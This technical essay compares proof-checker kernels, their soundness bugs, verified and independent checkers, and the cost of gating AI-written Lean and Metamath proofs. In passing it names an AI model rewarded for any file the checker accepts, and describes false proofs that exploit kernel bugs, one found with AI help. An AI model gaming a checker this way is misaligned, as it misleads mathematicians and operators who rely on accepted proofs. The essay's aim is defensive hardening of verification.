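Lean 3 and Lean 4 allow a rough comparison of a kernel before and after it gained features. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's developers rewrote almost everything else but kept this C++ kernel and extended it, mainly for speed. They added arithmetic on large numbers, direct access to the fields of structures, and support for nested inductive types. (An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its elements. It is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as when a tree's branches form a list of trees.) Soundness bugs followed, but Lean 4 also has far more users than Lean 3 had, so the extra features may not be the only reason.

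Two bugs became known within a week in July 2026. The Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only from inside the process that runs the kernel, where it could already cheat in more direct ways. Checking the proof in a separate process, as Comparator does, avoided the problem.

The other bug was more serious because Comparator did not stop it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Kumar had AI assistance, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof depended on a gap in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

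There is little evidence on the other three systems. *Isabelle's Metalogic* mentions one soundness problem, from 2016, which arose because Isabelle's kernel runs on several threads. It also notes that Isabelle lets users define one name differently for different types, and that Kunčar and Popescu had to work out when such definitions keep the logic consistent. There seems to be no public list of HOL Light's soundness bugs.

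Metamath has many verifiers and no official kernel. These programs do little more than substitute and compare, but bugs can still make them accept wrong proofs. An anonymous commenter in a Hacker News thread started by RebelPotato mentions finding soundness bugs in "a couple major verifiers", but gives no details. A better-documented case is the early version of Carneiro's Lean verifier, which checked the disjoint-variable conditions incorrectly.

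None of these bugs seems to have invalidated an accepted theorem. Triggering one usually takes a combination of features that ordinary mathematics doesn't need, and a mathematician who proves something false by accident will often notice. Neither protection applies to a program that generates proofs until the checker accepts one.

Rocq has fifty-five entries and Isabelle one or two, but this doesn't show that Isabelle is safer. Rocq's developers publish a list, and they include bugs in coqchk and in library axioms that a strict count of kernel bugs would leave out. The count also depends on how many people look for bugs. The Hacker News commenter argues that bugs remained in Metamath's verifiers because few people use the verifiers and even fewer read the code. Lean's two July bugs were already in the kernel before they were reported, so the count rose that month even though the kernel had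 not become worse. The location of the bugs is more informative than their number. In both Rocq and Lean, they cluster around features that save time or shorten proofs.

### Computation inside the kernel

Lean's arithmetic is one such feature. The kernel has 15 built-in functions on natural numbers, including addition, multiplication, division and remainder. The addition function works directly on binary numerals, so the kernel computes 2 + 2 in one operation.

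The fast operation is sound only if the library's `Nat.add` is addition, which the official kernel assumes without checking. Carneiro calls this technically unsound, but exploiting it would mean replacing Lean's most basic file of definitions, which Lean does not support. His checker, lean4lean, tests that a + 0 equals a and that a + `succ` n equals `succ` (a + n) when the definition is added to the library. By induction, these two equations determine every sum, so the fast operation is safe after this one short test.

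Lean also has a much riskier shortcut, `reduceBool`, which compiles a definition, runs it and accepts the true-or-false answer. The compiled code can call functions written in C, and a user can give a definition compiled code that does something entirely different from the definition. Carneiro describes `reduceBool` as "unsound by design". Mathlib avoids it, and lean4lean does not support it.

Rocq has two fast evaluators. One translates expressions into bytecode for a virtual machine, and the other translates them into OCaml and compiles them. The separate checker, rocqchk, has neither, so two of the six unfixed bugs on Rocq's list, both of which can corrupt memory, do not affect it. But rocqchk presumably needs much longer to check a proof that consists largely of computation, such as that of the four-colour theorem.

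Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness, has a fast evaluator without the added risk. Abrahamsson and colleagues added a function for computation to its kernel and extended the correctness proof to cover it. In their example, HOL Light would have to prove by rewriting that the list [5, 9, 1] sums to 15. Candle's function goes through the expression once, converts it to a simpler form, performs three ordinary additions and returns the theorem that the sum equals 15.

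The correctness proof has to connect the computer's addition with the addition that Candle's logic defines. Write ⌜n⌝ for the binary numeral that stands for n in the logic. The central fact is that, for all m and n, Candle's rules can derive

```
⌜m⌝ + ⌜n⌝ = ⌜m + n⌝
```

where the plus sign on the left is a symbol in Candle's logic and the one on the right is addition done by the computer. The proof goes through unary numbers. Abrahamsson and colleagues prove by induction on m that the equation holds for numerals built from zero and "add one", then that each binary numeral equals its unary counterpart. The unary numbers occur only in this general argument, so Candle never has to count in unary when it adds. The derivation also assumes the usual equations for addition. The user has to supply those as theorems at each call, because Candle starts without any definition of numbers.

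Abrahamsson and colleagues began with a function that could only add two numbers, then extended it to handle other arithmetic, if-then-else, recursive functions and finally faster lookup. They report that the finished function is several orders of magnitude faster than computation in other higher-order logic provers. CakeML's *Benchmarks used for ITP 2023 submission*, which includes a pattern from Conway's Game of Life, says that the HOL Light versions take several hours on a fast machine. The team also copied the function into HOL4's kernel with minor changes. There it made two large tasks ten times faster: running the CakeML compiler's type inferencer and running its back end, both inside the logic.

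A small kernel can therefore make checking very slow when proofs involve heavy computation, and a correctness proof can remove much of the reason for keeping the kernel small. However, the result is then harder to check elsewhere. Candle records no proofs, so it was enough to prove that a derivation exists for each computed answer. A tool that exports inferences, as hol2dk does for HOL Light, could export only the answer to such a computation, without its derivation. The receiving checker would need its own fast evaluator or have to reconstruct every step.

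### Checkers with correctness proofs

A verified checker comes with a proof, written in a proof assistant, that it accepts only correct proofs. The table compares five such checkers. The Metamath entry is the Lean program that Carneiro started and AI agents completed.

| Checker | Proved | Assumed or unfinished | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | every exported theorem is valid, down to the machine code | HOL4, the hardware, the code that displays output | computation several orders of magnitude faster than in other higher-order logic provers |
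| Isabelle proof checker | every accepted proof has a derivation in a formal version of Isabelle's logic | Isabelle/HOL, its code generator, 150 lines of connecting code | about 10 times the normal run |
| MetaRocq | the type checker is correct and complete for most of Rocq's logic | that conversion finishes; the guard checker | cannot yet check the standard library |
| lean4lean | the main functions are correct for a fixed library | inductive types, additions to the library | 21% to 41% slower than the C++ kernel |
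| Metamath verifier in Lean | the program meets Metamath's specification | Lean and its compiler | 42 s, against 0.57 s for metamath-knife |

Candle has the broadest guarantee. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, it covers the whole program, including the compiler that runs inside it, so OCaml's compiler and runtime no longer need to be trusted. The guarantee applies only to theorems sent through one output channel that the kernel controls, which users reach with `Kernel.print_thm`, and not to other text on the screen. A false check mark like the one in Lean would therefore not contradict Candle's guarantee, but a user who knows this limit would not rely on the mark.

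*Isabelle's Metalogic*, by Nipkow and Roßkopf, verifies a separate checker for the proofs that Isabelle can record, because optimisation and threads would make Isabelle's own kernel hard to verify. The verification took 10,000 lines of Isabelle, but a sceptic needs to read only the 300 that define the logic, plus the 150 lines of connecting code. The checker treats definitions as axioms, so the verification does not cover Isabelle's test that definitions are not circular.

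They ran it on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-9750H processor and 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Logic | Lines of source checked | Time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 4,500 | 45 s |
| Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory | 55,000 | 25 min |
| HOL, about 12% of the Main library | 10,000 | 26 min |

Nipkow and Roßkopf's verified checker took 90% of the running time on the HOL part, so Isabelle alone would have needed about two and a half minutes. Set theory went more than five times as fast per line because it doesn't use HOL's more complicated types. Kontroli, which has no correctness proof, needed about 3 minutes on seven threads for everything up to `Complex_Main`. Verified programs can also be fast, as lean4lean shows. The slowness of Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker comes mainly from missing sharing and simple data structures, and they planned to improve both. The checker spends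 much of its time looking up constants and types in plain lists, which get slower as the library grows.

Lean4lean closely follows the algorithms of the official C++ kernel but is written in Lean, so Carneiro can prove things about it. On a 2.1 GHz Intel i7-1255U, using one thread, it took 58.8 minutes to check mathlib and the libraries beneath it, while the C++ kernel took 44.5. In the Kernel Arena the gap on mathlib is smaller, at 20%. His proof covers the four central functions, which infer types, simplify expressions and test equality. It does not yet cover the function that adds a new theorem to the library, which the kernel needs to be usable.

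Part of the theory is also unproven. Carneiro's 2019 thesis included a proof that all the types of an expression are equal by conversion, but a lemma in that proof was wrong. He still believes the result and now lists it as a conjecture. The correctness of the checker depends on it, though the consistency of Lean's logic does not.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out proving Lean's consistency within Lean without further assumptions. The same restriction applies to MetaRocq, by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, which assumes that conversion in Rocq always finishes. That assumption would be false for Lean, because Abel and Coquand found a construction on which conversion can run forever. A checker for Lean therefore needs a limit to guarantee that it stops. Lean4lean limits how deeply its main functions can call one another, and a limit of 1,000 is enough for all of mathlib.

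Trying to prove a kernel correct can expose bugs that tests miss. Lean stores a summary of the variables in each expression in a small, fixed number of bits. Carneiro could not prove that the summary was always right, and traced the difficulty to an overflow. The overflow could make the kernel treat a sufficiently large expression as having no variables when it had some, which made it possible to derive a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the bug after Carneiro reported it. Work on MetaRocq exposed a bug in Rocq in a similar way.

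However, the finished proofs tend not to cover the parts where bugs keep appearing. Lean's Collatz bug was in nested inductive types, which lean4lean's proof does not cover. Three of the four Rocq advisories from after version 9.1 concern the guard checker, which MetaRocq takes as given. These parts have complicated rules, which make them both easy to get wrong and hard to verify, so for now the correctness proofs for Lean and Rocq reduce the risk mostly where it was already lower.

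### Running several checkers

Running existing checkers by different authors takes much less work than verifying one. If two checkers each miss one in a thousand proofs that are wrong by accident, and their faults are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. The set.mm project relies on this reasoning when it runs five verifiers on every change.

Rocq's list gives some support for it. Four of the six unfixed bugs do not affect the separate checker. Two of those four are in the command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. The command can fail to report that someone switched off a safety check, but the separate checker rejects the resulting file. The remaining two of the six affect the separate checker, and one of them is also in the kernel.

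The calculation does not hold when someone deliberately searches for bugs. Nanoda did not have the fault behind the Collatz "disproof", so running it alongside the official kernel would have exposed that proof. But according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, a single proof can exploit both a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in an external checker. Kumar demonstrated this with a bug in nanoda that its maintainers had only just fixed. An attacker therefore needs one unfixed bug in each checker, and AI models are making bugs easier to find. Lean still recommends a checker such as nanoda to Comparator's users, because exported proofs can also trigger some kernel bugs.

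Running a second checker takes little extra processor time. In the Arena, adding nano-lean to the official checker increases the time needed to check mathlib by 3%, and adding nanoda increases it by 47%. The bigger problem may be that some checkers reject valid proofs. Lean4lean rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, so a user who requires every checker to agree would have to investigate such rejections by hand or give up some valid proofs.

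## Which design makes machine-written proofs cheapest to accept or reject

Anyone who checks AI-written proofs fixes a statement in advance, already accepts some library, and must accept or reject a proof from a source that nobody has reason to trust. The source may be a model that makes mistakes, a model whose training rewarded it for any file the checker accepted, or a person trying to cheat.

### The cost of one accepted proof

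A simple formula covers the gate's computing time.

```
cost per accepted proof = attempts × (load + run + check)
```

Here `attempts` is the average number of submissions the gate handles for each one it accepts. If each submission independently has a 5% chance of being right, `attempts` is 1/0.05, or 20. `load` is the time to bring the accepted library into memory. `run` is the time to elaborate a proof script, and is zero for a Metamath proof or a Lean export file. `check` is the time the kernel takes to check the new proof alone.

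The formula leaves out the time to recheck the whole library, because a gate should rarely have to do that. The extra work that each new proof adds is usually what matters. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Rechecking mathlib before accepting each theorem would have taken 21.5 days even with nano-lean, almost twice as long as the whole project.

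*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that Claude's agents used, which keeps the computation needed to check each additional proof low. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs. A new proof cites other theorems by their statements alone, so the platform compiles only one file. The paper cites two ordinary Lean projects with large groups of agents in which recompilation made the queue for merging changes the main bottleneck.

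After proofs are checked separately, a full check is still needed to rule out circular citations, as with hol2dk's output. The morning after the last theorem was proved, the Anthropic team recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform, and a day later they built the whole tree as a single Lean project. An operator also needs a full check after moving to a new version of the library.

### Three submissions of one theorem

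The estimate below assumes that a gate receives the same theorem as an explicit Metamath proof, a Lean script and a Lean export file.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per accepted proof | 20 | assumed |
| Length of the Lean script | 100 lines of 50 characters | assumed |
| Running the script, kernel included | 14.5 ms a line | Ilin's build of mathlib |
| Official Lean kernel alone | 0.86 ms a line | Arena time for mathlib, divided by source lines |
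| nano-lean | 0.027 ms a line | the same |
| Loading mathlib's compiled files | 2 s | assumed |
| Length of the Metamath version | 100 average set.mm proofs | assumed |
| metamath-knife | 13 µs a proof | Bartlett's timings |
| Reading set.mm without checking it | 0.3 s | assumed to be half of a full run |

A hundred lines of mathlib contain about 12 theorems, so the estimate assumes that Metamath needs roughly eight times as many theorems. The inputs also combine times measured with different clocks and on different machines, so the results are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

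| Submission | Size | One attempt, library loaded afresh | One attempt, library in memory | 20 attempts, library in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath proof | 100 KB | 0.3 s | 1.3 ms | 0.03 s |
| Lean script | 5 KB | 3.5 s | 1.5 s | 29 s |
| Lean export file, nano-lean | 250 KB | 63 s | 2.7 ms | 0.05 s |

With the library already in memory, the script takes over 500 times as long to check as the export file, because checking it requires repeating the author's proof search. The twofold difference between Metamath and the export file is not meaningful, because it depends on a guess about the length of the Metamath version.

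If the library is loaded afresh, nano-lean, the fastest Lean checker, becomes the slowest choice because it would have to read and check mathlib's 5.9-gigabyte export before it reached the new proof. Keeping the library in memory requires a checker that can accept new declarations on top of old ones, as O'Rear's smm3 does for Metamath. The Arena times each checker on a complete file, so it doesn't test this. Alternatively, the gate could load mathlib's compiled files and run the official kernel on only the new declarations, which would take about 2.1 seconds under the same assumptions.

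A submitter's export file may also include a copy of every library declaration that the proof uses. The gate must either recheck those copies or compare them with the ones it has already accepted, because a changed definition could change what the theorem means.

The formula assumes that every attempt takes the same time, so it underestimates the checking time for any design whose failed scripts run until a time limit. If 5 of the 19 failed scripts each run for 60 seconds before the gate stops them, they add 300 seconds, about ten times as long as everything else takes. Lowering the time limit might then save more time than finding a faster kernel, at the risk of rejecting some slow but correct proofs.

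The operator can set the limit for a Metamath proof from the file's length, but length is a much poorer guide for a Lean export file.

Kernel speed matters more when a single proof is very large. Lean's official checker would take 3 hours 44 minutes to check twenty proof attempts the size of navier-stokes-euler, a 1.5-gigabyte test file in Lean's Kernel Arena, while nano-lean would take five and a half minutes. If the source behind that file, including the libraries it uses, matched mathlib's averages, it would have about 600,000 lines and take 2.4 hours of processor time to run once.

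The choice of second checker also affects both speed and acceptance here. Nanoda takes about 8.2 minutes on this file, only 27% less than the official checker, although it is more than twice as fast on mathlib. Lean4lean rejects the file even though the proof is valid, so requiring proofs to pass lean4lean would have excluded the third-largest proof in the suite.

### What AI projects use

Early machine-learning projects did not favour Lean. In 2019 Google researchers released HOList, an environment in which a neural network chose tactics for HOL Light. Chen and colleagues credit GPT-f, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, with the first machine-generated proofs that entered a formal library. GPT-f wrote Metamath proofs, whose steps all have the same simple form.

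The best-known recent proof-writing systems, including AlphaProof, the DeepSeek-Prover series and Aristotle, work in Lean. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean's timeline for March 2026 lists Leanstral, the first open-source coding agent made for Lean 4.

Machine-written proofs have grown very quickly. Gauss, an AI from the company Math, Inc., took two weeks to finish a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives its length as over 200,000 lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to produce it in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite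 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations. In November, Axiom released a 16-million-line library based on a reference work in algebraic geometry, which it describes in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

Mathlib's averages per source line give a rough idea of what it would take to recheck these proofs. All figures in the last three columns are estimates and exclude mathlib itself.

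| Proof | Lines of Lean | Export file | Official checker | nano-lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | 200,000 | 0.5 GB | 3 min | 5 s |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 33 GB | 3.1 h | 6 min |
| Stacks Project | 16 million | 40 GB | 3.8 h | 7 min |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 108 GB | 10 h | 19 min |

Memory might become a problem before time does. Nano-lean uses 5.0 gigabytes of memory to check mathlib's 5.9-gigabyte file, and at the same ratio it would need over 90 gigabytes for the classification of finite simple groups.

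Machine-written Lean may also take longer to compile per line than mathlib. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reports that a clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on a machine with 96 cores and 512 gibibytes of memory. That is at most 563 hours of processor time, or 69 seconds for each theorem together with its supporting lemmas. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to prove the theorem in Lean, counted 13.4 million lines in the proof and found that they took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The proof therefore took about three and a half times as long per line, so the estimates for rechecking it could be several times too low.

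However, some of the text creates little work for a kernel. In a self-assessment that Anthropic published, Claude noted that generated preambles account for 31% of the bytes. These preambles switch off parts of the library's automation so that a proof's surroundings don't change. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of declarations elsewhere in the project. The agents wrote each proof in isolation, which kept the marginal cost down but meant they often proved the same lemma again.

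Lean stops a script that exceeds a set amount of work, measured in "heartbeats". According to the same assessment, the Fermat project's general limit is 20 times Lean's default. About 11,700 of its files override that limit, some raising it to as much as 2,000 times the default and others removing it. An acceptance check that enforced the default limit would probably have rejected a large part of a correct proof.

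The Anthropic team also ran Comparator, which replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and then nanoda. They don't report how long either recheck took. They ran nanoda with small published patches that made it faster without changing its typing rules, which suggests that the unpatched version was slow on some of the proofs. A sceptic who relies on the nanoda result should read the patches too.

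### Carneiro's case for a hostile-proof format

In 2019, Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to withstand huge and possibly malicious proof files. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with an estimated 33-gigabyte export file, is close to the case he had in mind.

Many proof systems have convenience features that could lead to a contradiction but that "no reasonable person would use". This is tolerable when people know who wrote the proofs or can read them. It is not tolerable when a checker must decide which proofs to accept, because having to read every proof would defeat the checker's purpose. Carneiro therefore requires that no proof file can make the verifier misbehave, whether by accepting a false theorem or, for example, by exploiting a buffer overflow to send private data over the internet.

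His design runs the checker in its own process. Many proof assistants run their kernel inside a much larger program. If that program is written in C++, a memory error anywhere in it can corrupt even a carefully written kernel. With a separate process, the operating system protects the checker's memory, and bugs in the tool that produced the proof don't matter as long as the finished file passes.

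Carneiro also wants speed for a practical reason, which is that a check that takes hours has to run overnight on a server, while one that takes milliseconds can run between keystrokes or while a computer starts up. An author can save and reuse the results of a slow tactic without risking correctness. But if a gate reuses old verification results, the program that stores them must also be trusted, so the verifier has to be fast enough to run again each time.

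### The case for Lean

The strongest practical argument for Lean is mathlib. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses it throughout and adapts 106 files from two other Lean projects. An AI working in Metamath would have set.mm, but would have to prove or translate whatever set.mm lacked. Existing definitions also make problems easier to state. Problems submitted to Lean's leaderboard for AI proofs should be expressible mostly with definitions already in mathlib, perhaps with a page of additional setup.

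Automation also shortens what the model has to write, which may save more than a faster checker would. Claude produced about six billion output tokens (word fragments) for the Fermat proof, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, or about 203,000 per theorem. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent would need 34 minutes to write that many, while building the theorem once takes at most 69 seconds of processor time. Checking failed attempts would narrow that gap, but an hour on a processor core costs far less than an hour on the hardware that runs a large model. If an explicit format doubled the number of tokens, a faster checker could not make up for it.

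Tools can reduce how much a Metamath author has to write. Wheeler's *Metamath-lamp Guide* describes a browser tool in which the user can type the statement (3 + 1) = ((2 + 1) + 1) and the program finds the theorem that justifies it. A model with such a tool could write the intermediate statements and leave out the labels and substitutions. It would still have to write more steps than in Lean, where `rfl` is a complete proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

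Lean's developers have also adopted much of the architecture Carneiro wanted. Comparator keeps the trusted statement in a separate file and runs the submitter's code in a sandbox. It also avoids loading compiled .olean files into its own process, because a sophisticated attacker could put harmful data in them. The new checkers have removed most of the speed advantage, at least for ordinary proofs.

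A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) compares Lean to Python because people can now have an AI write either. Convenience for human authors is therefore a weaker argument for Lean than it used to be, though Lean's library and automation still save the AI work.

### Writing a script and submitting an object

A project can have both Lean's automation and a fast gate if the AI writes a script and the gate checks only the exported proof object. The AI's own computers run every script and send an export file only when one succeeds. In the worked example, the AI's computers would spend 29 seconds on 20 attempts, and the gate would spend 2.7 milliseconds on one export file. The total time hardly changes, but nearly all of it moves to the submitter, who needs the error messages from failed attempts anyway.

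Checking an export file instead of a Lean script also makes the gate safer to run. Tactics in a Lean script can run arbitrary code, while an export file contains only data, so an attacker has to find a fault in the checker or its parser. A saved export file also stays checkable as long as someone maintains a program that reads the format, but scripts stop working sooner. When the Anthropic team moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repair.

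*Carnap Ten Years Later* (Leach-Krouse, 2026) describes Carnap, a teaching system that uses the same division of labour to mark logic homework and has served over 45,000 students. Its proof checker runs in each student's browser, which let the whole service start on a $5-a-month server. The Lean Game Server, which checks proofs centrally, can handle an estimated 70 users at once. But Carnap's server records the browser's result without checking the proof again, so the marks are reliable only if students don't tamper with that result.

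In the new design, a compiler in the browser fills in the details a student leaves out and produces a Metamath Zero file, which a small verifier can check before the server stores it. Leach-Krouse's verifier has about 4,500 lines and checks a file of 2,723 axioms and theorems in 7.1 milliseconds, or 2.6 microseconds each. The server and the student interface were still unfinished in 2026, so nobody has yet tested the design with a full class.

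Proof objects can be much larger than scripts, so they take longer to send. In the worked example, the export file is 50 times the size of the script. For the Fermat proof, transferring an estimated 33 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take over four minutes, nearly as long as nano-lean's estimated checking time. Compression would presumably help, since the format is repetitive text.

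Lean export files are shorter than Metamath Zero's, but their checking times are still less predictable. For a system that accepts proofs from anonymous submitters, predictable checking time may matter more than file size. A company that checks its own model's output can more easily rerun the check when a proof times out.

### Confirming the statement and the axioms

A proof can be correct but prove the wrong theorem, and Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes a way to catch this. The operator writes a Challenge file containing the theorem statement, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. The submitter supplies a Solution file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator compiles and exports both files, then confirms that every declaration used in the statement is identical in the two exports. Without this comparison, a submitter could redefine "prime number" and prove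 something trivial under the original wording.

Comparator next checks that the operator permits every axiom the proof depends on. Most operators would allow Lean's three standard axioms, which state that equivalent propositions are equal, that equivalent elements become equal in a quotient type, and that one can choose an element from any non-empty type. Finally, Comparator replays the solution through the kernel and, if the operator wishes, through nanoda.

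Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the list of axioms matters. When asked for a one-byte piece of a string at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition returned the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. The proof derived a contradiction from these two answers, but it had to use the tactic `native_decide` to bring in the compiled one, and that tactic adds an axiom. Lean's axiom report therefore listed four axioms instead of the standard three, and a check that permitted only those three would have rejected the proof.

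Metamath Zero makes the same comparison against its statement file. An acceptance check for ordinary Metamath proofs has to be stricter because Metamath definitions are axioms. The simplest rule is to reject every submission that adds an axiom.

The comparison works less well if the submitter has to supply part of the statement. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by defining a proposition `ChallengeSolution` and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended definition is "true" or "false", but a submitter could use the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Comparator would accept it, so someone or something else has to check the definition.

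No checker can verify that the operator's formal statement means what the operator intended. Chen and colleagues cite an automated audit by Bourigault and colleagues that rated only about 43% of a set of proved statements as faithful to their informal originals. On Prove2Me, a person has to approve the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the important intermediate results one by one. To help people who don't read Lean, a separate AI agent, given only the formal text, translates it back into ordinary mathematics for the person to compare with the source. The lemmas that agents add along the way don't need this review, because a badly chosen lemma can't make the main theorem false. In the Fermat project, people wrote only the statement of the theorem, which is one line of the 13 million.
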